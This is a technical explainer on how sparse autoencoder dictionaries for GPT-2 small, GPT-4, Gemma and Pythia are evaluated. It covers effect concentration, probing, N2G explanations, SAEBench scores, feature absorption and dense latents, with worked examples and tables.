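L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. V is the vocabulary size, and T is the number of positions, here 16. If m entries change by the same amount a and the rest don't change, L1 is ma and L2 is a√m, so (L1/L2)² is m. The squared ratio therefore gives an effective number of affected tokens, and dividing it by V·T turns it into a share.

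For example, take a vocabulary of five tokens and a single position. If removing a latent changes the logits by (5, 2, 2, 2, 2), the median is 2, and subtracting it leaves (3, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only one token has really been affected. The table gives the score for this vector and three others:

| Changes after subtracting the median | (L1/L2)² | Share of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 20% |
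| (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.6 | 32% |
| (3, 3, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 40% |
| (3, −3, 3, −3, 0) | 4 | 80% |

In the second row, the weaker effect counts as a little over half a token.

The score was 10% to 14% for GPT-2 small's latents. Removing single coordinates of the residual stream gave 60%, close to the roughly 64% expected from random, normally distributed changes. If such changes have standard deviation σ, their average absolute size is σ√(2/π), so the expected score is 2/π.

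The latents' effects are clearly more concentrated than those of single coordinates, but "sparse" overstates how concentrated they are. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 10% to 14% is equivalent to about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at every position. Single coordinates are also a weak baseline, since there was little reason to expect them to be meaningful.

The score also ignores the size of the effect, so changes of (0.03, 0, 0, 0, 0) score the same as (3, 0, 0, 0, 0), and a latent with almost no influence can look ideal. It combines concentration over the vocabulary with concentration over positions, so a latent with random effects on the whole vocabulary at one position, and no effect at the other 15, would score only about 4%.

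Latents generally had more concentrated effects in larger dictionaries. Their effects also became more concentrated as k increased, until the trend reversed at k = 512. As k approaches the activation's 768 dimensions, an autoencoder can do well by learning the directions that explain the most variance and using them on most tokens. Gao and colleagues checked for this by measuring how often the 768 most active latents were used. This kind of solution began to appear at around k = 256 and was much more pronounced at k = 512, where the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret.

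### Whether real features should have sparse effects

This test rests on the hypothesis that if a model's computations are sparse, each of its natural features should affect only a few things downstream. The training loss doesn't reward concentrated effects, so finding them is some evidence that the latents correspond to parts of the computation. The reversal at k = 512 supports this, since the score got worse just as the latents became harder to interpret.

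But some real features ought to have broad effects. A feature for "this text is in French" should raise the logits of thousands of French tokens and lower those of thousands of English ones. A latent that activates on one stock phrase and predicts its last word would score far better, though it would explain much less about how the model works. Splitting a broad concept into many narrow latents could therefore improve a dictionary's score.

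In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that latents active on a large share of tokens serve functional roles in the model, although many researchers had regarded them as a training fault. The result concerns how often latents activate rather than how broadly they affect the output, but it is a reason not to treat any kind of sparsity as a requirement for real features.

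The evidence on how strongly latents affect the model's predictions is mixed. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 small's activations along the directions of latents that were inactive on a given text. This changed the predictions more than a step in a purely random direction did. Whether it also changed them more than a more realistic random step depended on the type of autoencoder and its L0. Latents from sparser autoencoders had stronger effects, while in OpenAI's experiment latents from less sparse autoencoders had more concentrated effects, so the choice of k may involve a trade-off between strength and concentration.

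## Tests against labelled concepts and simple explanations

Removing a latent shows how it affects the model's predictions, but not what the latent means. Gao and colleagues studied meaning in two ways, one starting from concepts people had already labelled and the other from individual latents.

### Probing for known concepts

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to see whether those numbers carry a particular piece of information. Gao and colleagues collected 61 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels. For each dataset, they fitted a separate probe to every latent in the dictionary, using only that latent's score, and recorded the lowest loss that any latent achieved:

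min over i, w, b of E[−y ln σ(wz_i + b) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(wz_i + b))]

Here y is 1 if the label is yes and 0 if it is no, and z_i is the score of latent i before TopK. The probe has two adjustable numbers, w and b. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns its output into a probability, and E is the average over the examples. The probe loss of a dictionary is the average of these 61 minimum losses, so lower is better. The ICLR version adds the minus signs missing from the June 2024 formula. Minimising the formula without them would select the worst possible probe.

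Suppose half of the texts in a dataset are French. A probe that always assigns a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a latent lets the probe assign 90% to the right answer every time, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. But if the latent scores high on only a fifth of the French texts and equally low on everything else, the best possible loss is about 0.62. Five such latents could together identify French perfectly, but the dictionary would still get 0.62. Dictionaries that give each concept a single latent therefore do better on this test.

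The datasets cover very different kinds of concept:

| Group | Datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word phrases | 21 | "blood pressure", "prime factors", "trial court" |
| Languages | 9 | Greek, Swedish, Portuguese |
| Question answering and common sense | 9 | Science questions, physical common sense |
| Facts about people | 8 | Whether someone is alive, or is an athlete |
| News topics | 4 | Sports, business |
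| Ethics | 4 | Justice, deontology |
| Other | 6 | Amazon reviews, toxic comments, text written by GPT-2 |

About half of the average comes from fixed phrases and languages, which are obvious in the text. It is much less clear that a model should have one direction for, say, the ethics datasets. Gao and colleagues say the test's major limitation is that it makes strong assumptions about which features are natural. They also call it "quite noisy" and suggest using more and better tasks. Its main advantage is that it takes little compute.

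### Probe scores on GPT-2 and GPT-4

On GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally had lower probe loss. Raising k lowered the loss at first and then raised it, with clearly worse results at k = 512. TopK autoencoders generally did better than ReLU ones at the same sparsity, and both did much better than raw channels, the individual coordinates of the residual stream.

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues tracked the probe loss of dictionaries with about 131,000, 1 million and 16 million latents during training. The best raw channels gave a baseline average loss of 0.600. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, latents that matched the labelled concepts began to develop after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens, and the loss then fell below the baseline.

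Because the test keeps the best of millions of latents, the autoencoder has more chances than the residual stream to match a label by luck. If none of the 16 million latents were related to the label, the best one would still beat a coin flip by roughly 0.015 with 1,000 balanced examples, and by about ten times as much with 100. But luck is a poor explanation for the improvement during training, since the autoencoder had 16 million latents from the start. Training made the latents match human labels better, even though it used no labels.

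The probe uses each latent's score before TopK, so a latent can do well in this test even if it is seldom among the top k. A good probe loss therefore shows that the encoder has a direction for the concept, but not that the matching latent is active when someone inspects a text.

### Explanations that are too broad

Labelled datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the latents in a large dictionary. For the rest, researchers usually read some texts that activate a latent and guess what the texts have in common. Gao and colleagues warn that this can create an illusion of interpretability, because the guess may fit all of those texts but also many others that don't activate the latent.

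Recall and precision measure how well an explanation matches a latent's activations. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the explanation predicts. Precision is the share of the predicted activations that actually occur.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" takes an example from Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. One feature activated at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activation on every "stop" still got a high score. If a sample of text contains "stop" 1,000 times, and 50 of those follow "don't" or "can't", the explanation has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. A test that mostly uses texts where the feature is active will include few of the other 950 cases, where the explanation is wrong.

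The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries because their latents are rarer and more specific, so a loose description covers more text where the latent is inactive. Measuring precision properly means checking the explanation on a lot of text, which takes a huge amount of compute if GPT-4 has to predict every activation.

### Neuron to Graph

Gao and colleagues therefore turned to a much cheaper and cruder method called Neuron to Graph (N2G), which Alex Foote and colleagues had published in 2023. Its explanations are lists of short token sequences, some with wildcards that match any token. OpenAI's improved version builds them as follows:

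1. Take a random sample of up to 16 tokens on which the latent is active, with the text leading up to each.
2. For each one, find the shortest ending of the text that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each token in that ending with a blank padding token. If the latent still activates, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. Insert a padding token at the beginning to see whether the latent depends on the absolute position in the text.
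5. Combine the resulting patterns into one explanation, and measure its recall on up to 16 other activations.

Suppose the latent has a value of 8 at the end of "The crowd shouted don't stop", and each word is one token. The word "stop" alone gives 1, which is too weak, but "don't stop" gives 6, so the program keeps those two words. Replacing "don't" with padding turns the latent off, so "don't" stays in the pattern. If replacing "ever" in "don't ever stop" made no difference, the pattern would become "don't", any token, "stop".

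This method is more likely to produce explanations that are too narrow than too broad. If the 16 sampled texts contain only "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation will miss "won't stop", which lowers recall. The method is very unlikely to describe a latent for a concept that people can express in hundreds of ways.

The June 2024 version of the paper shows two latents from opposite ends of the range of N2G scores. For the first, N2G has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so its predictions are almost always right but it misses nearly half of the latent's activations. The sample texts include "pranks", "Prankster" and "Puns". For the second, precision is 0.06 and recall is 0.05, and the texts are full of dates, times, serial numbers and usernames. This latent may be meaningless, or it may follow a rule about digits that a few literal sequences can't express. Gao and colleagues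 acknowledge that N2G captures only very simple patterns. The recall for a single latent is also a rough estimate because it is based on 16 test activations, which gives a standard error of about 0.12 when the true value is near 0.56.

Averages over many latents are more reliable. On GPT-2 small, N2G worked best for dictionaries with many latents and a low k. The exception was a dictionary of 2,048 latents with k = 512, which scored well because its average latent is active on a quarter of all tokens and many are active far more often. For a latent active on 90% of tokens, the uninformative explanation "any token" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%.

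With the same number of latents and a similar L0, N2G explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall and slightly over 0.9 times the precision of those of ReLU latents. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. This is plausible because N2G draws its test cases at random from all nonzero activations, including the weak ones that ReLU lets through.

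### Running GPT-2 on explained latents

Precision and recall don't account for how strongly a latent activates, and they count every latent equally, regardless of how much it matters to the model. Downstream loss has neither problem, but a dictionary can do well on it with latents that nobody understands. Gao and colleagues combined the two approaches by running GPT-2 small on latent values predicted from the N2G explanations.

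For each token, the N2G patterns give every latent a simulated value s. The researchers multiply it by a constant chosen for that latent:

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

Here a is the latent's true value, and the averages are over a training set of tokens. This choice of c minimizes the squared error between cs and a. Suppose a pattern matches ten tokens with s = 1, and the latent is active on only one, with a value of 5. Then c is 5/10, or 0.5, so the simulation predicts a weak activation on all ten. An explanation with poor precision therefore contributes little, and one with poor recall leaves the latent at zero when it should be active.

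The decoder then builds an activation from the simulated values, and GPT-2 small continues its computation from it. Larger and sparser autoencoders gave lower loss. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone.

A bigram model is a weak baseline for a transformer. Replacing the real latents with N2G's simulations lost most of what they contributed to the predictions. Some of that loss comes from latents that have no simple meaning, and some from latents with a simple meaning that N2G can't represent, so it doesn't show that most of the dictionary is uninterpretable. Separating the two would require a better explainer. The published result covers only GPT-2 small, and the latents OpenAI found in GPT-4 tended to be more complex, which would make N2G a worse fit.

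### Where the measures disagree

All of OpenAI's tests generally favoured larger dictionaries, but they disagreed about how many latents should be active:

| Measure on GPT-2 small | More latents | Higher k, up to about 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe loss | Better | Better |
| N2G explanations | Better | Worse |
| GPT-2 run on explained latents | Better | Worse |
| Concentration of effects when removing a latent | Better | Better |

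The best layer also depended on the metric. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents with k = 32, N2G explanations were better for latents from early layers, but latents from later layers had lower probe loss and more concentrated effects.

One plausible reason is that different kinds of latent score well on N2G and on the probes. N2G does best with latents tied to particular tokens, which are common in early layers. Many of the probe tasks need a latent that responds to a whole topic or language, however the text is worded. A low k could therefore score well on explanations but poorly on probes because it produces narrow latents. If so, the best k depends on what the dictionary is used for. Outsiders don't know the k of the 16-million-latent autoencoder, so they can't tell where it falls on this trade-off.

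### Automated scoring with language models

N2G was a stopgap, and most later work went back to explanations in ordinary English. In the method from 2023, one language model writes an explanation and another uses it to predict the latent's value on every token. Gao and colleagues scored model-written explanations for 400 random latents from each of their GPT-2 small autoencoders. They had difficulty finding any trend in the scores, except that the scores could partly detect autoencoders with very dense latents.

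In a version that needs less compute, the second model only has to pick out the texts that activate the latent. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, uses this version with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o mini writes a description from texts that activate the latent. It then gets 14 new texts in random order: ten chosen at random, two on which the latent is most active, and two sampled in proportion to how strongly they activate it. The score is the share of texts that GPT-4o mini classifies correctly.

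A judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about the ten random texts nearly every time and score about 71%, so scores in the 80s are less impressive than they look. The "don't stop" problem also remains. The ten random texts contain 1,280 tokens, so if "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, there is an 88% chance that none of them includes it. In that case, the explanation "stop" scores the same as the correct one. Anthropic's pairs of nearly identical sentences are a stricter test in this respect.

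Karvonen and colleagues also trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on two copies of Pythia-1B, one with its trained weights and one with random weights. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. Apparently, latents can be easy to describe because of patterns in the text, without reflecting anything the model has learned. Probing separated the two models much better, and latents from the random model did about as badly as raw channels or worse.

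### The design of SAEBench

SAEBench covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, including ReLU, TopK, Gated and JumpReLU. Each has about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained them all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The subject models are Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Each design appears at six levels of sparsity, because many scores depend heavily on L0.

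| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description predicts when a latent is active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can identify a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a word's first letter fails on some words because other latents take over |
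| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city or person and leave the others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on, say, gender to guess a profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

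The probing test is based on OpenAI's and has 35 tasks from five sources. It selects the latent whose average value differs most between the yes and no examples, rather than fitting a probe to every latent, and then tests a probe for that latent on texts held out from training. Raw channels of Gemma 2 2B reach an accuracy of 0.65, where higher is better. This can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.600, because that figure is a loss.

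All the autoencoders clearly beat that baseline. Principal component analysis, which uses the directions along which activations vary most, is a tougher baseline. The autoencoders beat it by much less with a single latent than with five.

### TopK's scores

At L0 below 100, TopK ranked second of seven designs on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK. BatchTopK is a close relative that applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. At L0 between 100 and 500, most of the designs were about equal.

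For the other tests, *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a different variant of TopK, gives scores on Gemma 2 2B at the same layer. Small gaps between designs mean little unless they exceed the noise in the test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured that noise by running each test five times on a single dictionary with different random seeds. The last column shows how large a difference between two single runs has to be before it is probably real:

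| Test (higher is better) | TopK | JumpReLU | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.035 |
| SCR | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.031 to 0.086 |
| TPP | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.039 to 0.083 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.004 |
| Absorption, reversed | 0.76 | 0.75 | Not measured |
| Unlearning, reversed | 0.88 | 0.90 | Not measured |

The SCR and TPP ranges cover different numbers of removed latents. The gaps on probing, SCR and TPP are too small to separate the two designs. The RAVEL gap could be real, but it is small and the scores are rounded.

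### Whether reconstruction predicts the other scores

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction at low L0 does not reliably predict the other scores, though ReLU autoencoders, which were worst on loss recovered, also trailed the other designs on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Surprisingly, ReLU had the best single-latent probing results of any design when L0 was above 200.

Among the better designs, reconstruction error is a poor guide to how dependable the latents are. The clearest case is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct activations with small parts of its dictionary as well as with the whole. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compared it with BatchTopK at 40 active latents per token. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, against 72% for BatchTopK, but its absorption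 rate was 0.05 against 0.49. Choosing by reconstruction error would have favoured BatchTopK, even though its first-letter latents were far less dependable.

Absorption follows from limiting the number of active latents. Suppose one latent stands for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake". But if the "snake" latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, that latent can represent both features, and the autoencoder can activate a different latent in place of the "starts with S" one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows this with a BatchTopK autoencoder on artificial data with 12 known features. Absorption appeared even without an L1 penalty because it improved reconstruction at a fixed k, and TopK training favours it for the same reason.

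OpenAI's tests would mostly miss a latent's failure to activate on some examples of a concept. N2G compares an explanation with the latent's own activations, so a latent for "starts with S, except 'snake'" could score very well. Probe loss would rise only slightly if the exceptions were rare.

SAEBench gives mixed support to the claim that larger dictionaries are better. Loss recovered and automated interpretability improved as dictionaries grew, in line with OpenAI's results. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka, and SCR got worse in most. Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries showed the same pattern up to 1 million latents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found more absorption in higher-capacity dictionaries when it tested another open model, Qwen-2.5-3B. However, SAEBench gave every dictionary the same amount of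 training data, so the larger ones may have been less fully trained.

More data doesn't necessarily help, though. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares BatchTopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for Qwen3-8B, trained with different data budgets:

| Test (higher is better) | 5 million, chosen at random | 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.984 | 0.989 |
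| Automated interpretability | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| Absorption, reversed | 0.974 | 0.880 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.703 | 0.669 |
| SCR | 0.282 | 0.180 |
| TPP | 0.303 | 0.247 |

Reconstruction improved slightly, but four of the other five scores fell. The drop in probing is about the size of the noise Chanin measured.

### How far to trust the benchmark

SCR and TPP have flaws besides noise. When Chanin tested dictionaries at different stages of training, both scores fell as training went on if the test removed 500 latents, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones even at a standard setting. He recommends dropping both tests. The part of the case against reconstruction as a guide that rests on SCR and TPP is therefore weak. The absorption results don't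 depend on them, but his audit didn't cover absorption.

Probing was the most reliable measure. On the artificial data, single-latent probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. Dictionaries with high probing scores can still differ widely. When the probe could use 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary got over 99% accuracy on individual features, but the average match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

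Gao and colleagues suggested that more tasks would make their noisy probe test more reliable, and a newer version of the SAEBench test supports this. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and a more careful fitting procedure, and the smallest difference it can reliably detect for a single latent is 0.004, down from 0.035. But it separated variants of the same design poorly. In Chanin's comparisons, reconstruction error distinguished dictionaries more clearly than any test of latent quality, which helps explain why researchers keep using it.

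Karvonen and colleagues found that the tests based on labelled concepts gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma 2 2B, probably because the smaller model represents those concepts less well. OpenAI's detailed probe results come from GPT-2 small, which is about the same size as Pythia-160M, so they may be a poor guide to GPT-4.

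## Inspection of individual latents in GPT-4 and GPT-2

To learn what a particular latent responds to, people have to read the texts that activate it, for example in OpenAI's web viewer. Scores averaged over a whole dictionary don't contain this information. Gao and colleagues examined many latents this way. Their observations are informal and lack counts, but they include failures as well as successes.

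### Latents with a recognisable pattern

OpenAI's announcement labels one GPT-4 latent as phrases about things, especially humans, being flawed. In the sample texts, a parent admits to having terrible days, a programmer writes that every software system has "warts", and a religious writer says that churches exist on an imperfect Earth. These passages share few words, so the latent seems to respond to an idea rather than particular words. But another of the five samples praises the "perfection" of the images in a person's brain, with "not the slightest blurring". Five samples are too few to tell whether the latent also covers perfection or that activation is spurious.

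Gao and colleagues also found GPT-4 latents that activate on the same concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings (systems with addition, subtraction and multiplication, like the whole numbers). The multilingual latents are stronger evidence that latents can track concepts rather than specific tokens, because a concept's translations often have no tokens in common. For GPT-4, though, the researchers describe only the texts that activate a latent, not how the latent changes the model's predictions.

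The GPT-2 small latents tended to be simpler, but Gao and colleagues looked at both sides. The table describes three of them, with invented example words:

| Latent | Where it activates | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Broken repetition | On "pink" in "red green blue yellow … red green pink" | Another break in a later repetition, but also "yellow" as the very next word |
| Quotation | Inside quotation marks, especially when one quotation contains another | Closing marks, including tokens that close both quotations at once |
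| Repeated capitalised phrase | On "Marie", if "Marie Curie" appeared earlier | "Curie" |

For all three latents, the effect on the predictions fits the text that triggers the latent. This is better evidence that the pattern is real than a list of texts alone, because there would be no reason to expect a matching effect if the reader had imagined the pattern. Gao and colleagues suggest that these latents may belong to interesting circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together), but they did not trace any.

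### Finding the profanity latent

Because 131,072 latents are too many to read through, Gao and colleagues searched for a swearing latent using a method that Templeton and colleagues had also used. They wrote a prompt by hand and chose some "positive" next tokens, such as swear words, and some "negative" ones, such as polite alternatives. The method uses the difference between the logits of the two groups.

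Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients in neural networks, then gives the slope of that difference with respect to every latent. Multiplying each latent's value by its slope estimates how much the latent contributes:

contribution of latent i ≈ z_i × (slope of the logit difference with respect to z_i)

Both factors matter, as three invented latents show:

| Latent | Value | Slope | Product |
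|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Latent A ranks highest. Latent B is the most active but hardly affects swearing, and Latent C would affect it strongly but is inactive in this prompt. The researchers examine the highest-ranking latents to see what they represent.

The product estimates the effect of setting the latent to zero, and it is exact only if the rest of the model responds linearly. It is fast to compute because one backward pass covers all the active latents. With k = 32 and a 20-token prompt, removing them one at a time would take 640 runs of the model.

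In a GPT-2 small dictionary with 131,072 latents and k = 32, this search quickly found several latents relevant to safety, including ones for profanity and child sexual content. Gao and colleagues then clamped the profanity latent, fixing its value while the model generated text. When the value was negative, the model swore significantly less, though it still sometimes copied swear words from the prompt.

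The experiment shows that this direction influences swearing. It is weaker evidence about the latent's normal role, because latents are ordinarily zero or positive and a negative value pushes the activation somewhere the autoencoder itself would not. Gao and colleagues also give no figures for the reduction in swearing, no comparison with a simpler method, and no check on whether the rest of the text got worse.

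### Random activations and selected ones

A latent's strongest activations usually make it look easier to interpret than it is. Suppose a latent activates on 1,000 tokens in a sample of text, and only the strongest 100 fit a clear concept. All of the top 20 would fit the concept, but only about two of 20 activations drawn at random would.

Gao and colleagues therefore also looked at random activations. Most latents in GPT-2 small still seemed interpretable, but the results for GPT-4 were worse. They list among the paper's limitations that a large fraction of random activations, "especially in GPT-4, are not yet adequately monosemantic". OpenAI likewise acknowledges in its announcement that many latents activate with no clear pattern or on text unrelated to their usual concept, and that "we don't have good ways to check the validity of interpretations".

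Gao and colleagues believe that better techniques, more latents and more training tokens could overcome this. That is possible, but the evidence comes mainly from trends on GPT-2 small, and the 16-million-latent dictionary was already their largest. Without a count of how many GPT-4 latents are clear, the amount of improvement still needed is unknown.

The choice of latents matters as much as the choice of texts. If only one latent in 10,000 were clearly interpretable, a dictionary of 16 million would still contain 1,600 that an announcement could use as examples. The imperfection latent shows that such latents exist, but not how common they are. To estimate that, raters would have to judge a random sample of latents without knowing which dictionary each one came from, as in the human study of Gated autoencoders.

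Even a random sample of a latent's activations leaves out the texts where the latent should have activated but didn't. A viewer that shows only activating texts can reveal that a latent activates too broadly, but it wouldn't reveal that a latent for flaws misses half of all complaints about flaws. The N2G scores address both kinds of error, but only for simple token patterns.

### Dense latents in GPT-2 small

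Some latents are active so often that a label hardly seems to apply. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, the average latent is active on about 0.1% of tokens. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in a variety of GPT-2 small dictionaries for layer 8, and the same few kept turning up:

| Recurring latent | Share of tokens | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Late position | About 40% | Activates more strongly later in the context |
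| Early position | About 35% | Activates more strongly earlier in the context, except on the first token |
| First token | About 30% | Very strong on the first token, much weaker and apparently meaningless elsewhere |
| Repetition | About 20% | Strongest on series of dates, numbers, repeated phrases or chess moves |

The two position latents would probably be active even more often if TopK didn't cut off their lower values. The repetition latent shows how misleading top activations can be. Its strongest activations are on highly repetitive text, but randomly sampled ones mostly look unrelated to repetition. Gao and colleagues suspect that the first-token latent's weak activations are interference, because other tokens' activations happen to extend slightly along the same direction.

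With k = 32, these four latents together make up on average about 1.25 of the 32 active latents per token, or 4%. They are outliers in how often they activate. Across all latents, the logarithm of the share of tokens on which each is active roughly followed a bell curve, without the separate clusters that Bricken and colleagues had seen in their dictionaries.

At k = 512, where the scaling trends also break down, density extends beyond a few outlier latents. An average token activates 512 latents, so if the 768 most active latents accounted for all activations, each would be active on two-thirds of tokens on average. At k = 32, the 768 most active latents could be active on at most about 4% of tokens on average.

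### Opposed pairs

The ten densest latents often included pairs whose decoder directions were almost exactly opposite. The first-token and repetition latents always seemed to have such a partner, and the rarer latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues guess that this is a training failure in which the denser latent activates when it shouldn't and its partner cancels it out.

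A more favourable explanation is that a latent's value can't go below zero, so one latent can represent only half of a quantity that varies in both directions around an average. To represent the whole range, an autoencoder can use one latent for each half.

Sun and colleagues found many such pairs in dictionaries, including TopK ones, for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. They compared each latent with every other latent, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two encoder patterns by that of the two decoder directions, and kept the highest product as the latent's score. If both similarities are −0.96, the product is about 0.92. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and denser latents generally scored higher.

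The encoder result is a problem for the cancellation theory. In OpenAI's encoder, if two latents have exactly opposite patterns, one has a negative score whenever the other has a positive one. They could be active at different times, but they could hardly ever be active together and cancel each other. Cancellation is still possible in pairs whose decoder directions are opposite but whose encoder patterns are not, and Gao and colleagues report only the decoder directions.

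### Whether dense latents are defects

Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They found the subspace spanned by the dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) in a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and removed it from the model's activations. A new autoencoder trained on the remaining activations learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

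This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses it, because removing any direction with large, constant variation might have the same effect. For that, Sun and colleagues looked at what individual dense latents do. They identified six kinds:

| Kind | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context |
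| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in this particular text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next, some of which control how confident the prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most |

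The position latents match what OpenAI saw in GPT-2 small. It makes sense that they are dense, since every token has a position. The alphabet latents have an obvious function too. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R.

Inspecting context-binding latents can mislead because what they represent seems to vary from text to text. One opposed pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a language model judge which latent's example texts the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

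The latents may therefore have meanings that change from one document to the next, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a fixed meaning that is just hard to describe. Such a latent would appear to have no pattern in a viewer that shows short excerpts from unrelated documents. Some of the GPT-4 latents that look meaningless could be of this kind, but nobody has checked.

The evidence that dense latents are real features is incomplete. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their detailed interpretations also come from JumpReLU dictionaries for one model. Still, density alone seems a poor reason to discard a latent, and OpenAI's recurring position latents are probably real features.

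### Two parts of the residual stream

Gao and colleagues also looked for structure across the whole dictionary. If the residual stream consists of separate subspaces, each latent's encoder pattern should lie mostly within one of them. In a four-dimensional space, for example, some latents might depend only on the first coordinate and others only on the remaining three. If the space were rotated, this split would not be visible in single coordinates.

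To find such a split, they applied a singular value decomposition to the matrix of encoder patterns. This gives a set of perpendicular directions and shows how much each latent uses each one. They then used a program called UMAP to sort the latents so that those using the directions in similar ways were next to each other.

Two groups appeared, with a fuzzy boundary. About 25% of latents mostly used one quarter of the dimensions, and the other 75% mostly used the rest. Latents in the smaller group seemed to respond to a narrower range of tokens, which Gao and colleagues checked with an effective number of tokens:

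m = exp(−Σ p_v ln p_v)

Here p_v is token v's share of the latent's average squared activation, summed over the vocabulary. (The June 2024 version omits the minus sign, without which m could never exceed 1.) A latent that responds equally to four tokens has m = 4. If one token has a share of 0.7 and three others have 0.1 each, m is about 2.6. Every latent in the smaller group scored below 100, while some in the larger group reached 1,000.

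The model may keep information about the current word in a separate part of the residual stream and use the rest for context, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Latents in the smaller group also had longer encoder vectors, and Gao and colleagues note that this difference alone could cause the decomposition to separate the groups. They did not test whether the model treats the two subspaces differently.

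### The GPT-2 small dictionaries

Outsiders can examine the GPT-2 small latents much more freely, because they have the weights. OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, the code repository, has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the contents. The repository also held an earlier set of dictionaries from 2023, and people sometimes confuse the two:

| | 2023 release | June 2024 release |
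|---|---|---|
| Latents | 32,768 | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty of 0.01 | TopK, probably with k = 32 |
| Sites | MLP neurons and MLP output | Attention output, MLP output, and the residual stream after each |
| Layers | All 12 | All 12 |

In each transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens and the MLP processes each token separately. The older dictionaries decompose what a single MLP computes, so they don't capture all the information present at that point in the model. According to the 2023 instructions, they were trained on only about 64 million tokens.

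OpenAI's instructions for the 2024 release don't specify k. The value of 32 is an inference from the paper, which uses it when comparing layers (with 32,768 latents) and in the profanity search (with 131,072 latents). The example code includes a name for the MLP neurons, which may be left over from the 2023 release. Neuronpedia's configuration page gives the context length as 64 tokens and the dataset as OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

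The example code's normalized MSE differs from the paper's because the code divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation. If the mean activation accounted for 80% of the activations' average squared length, always predicting that mean would score 0.2 in the code and 1 in the paper.

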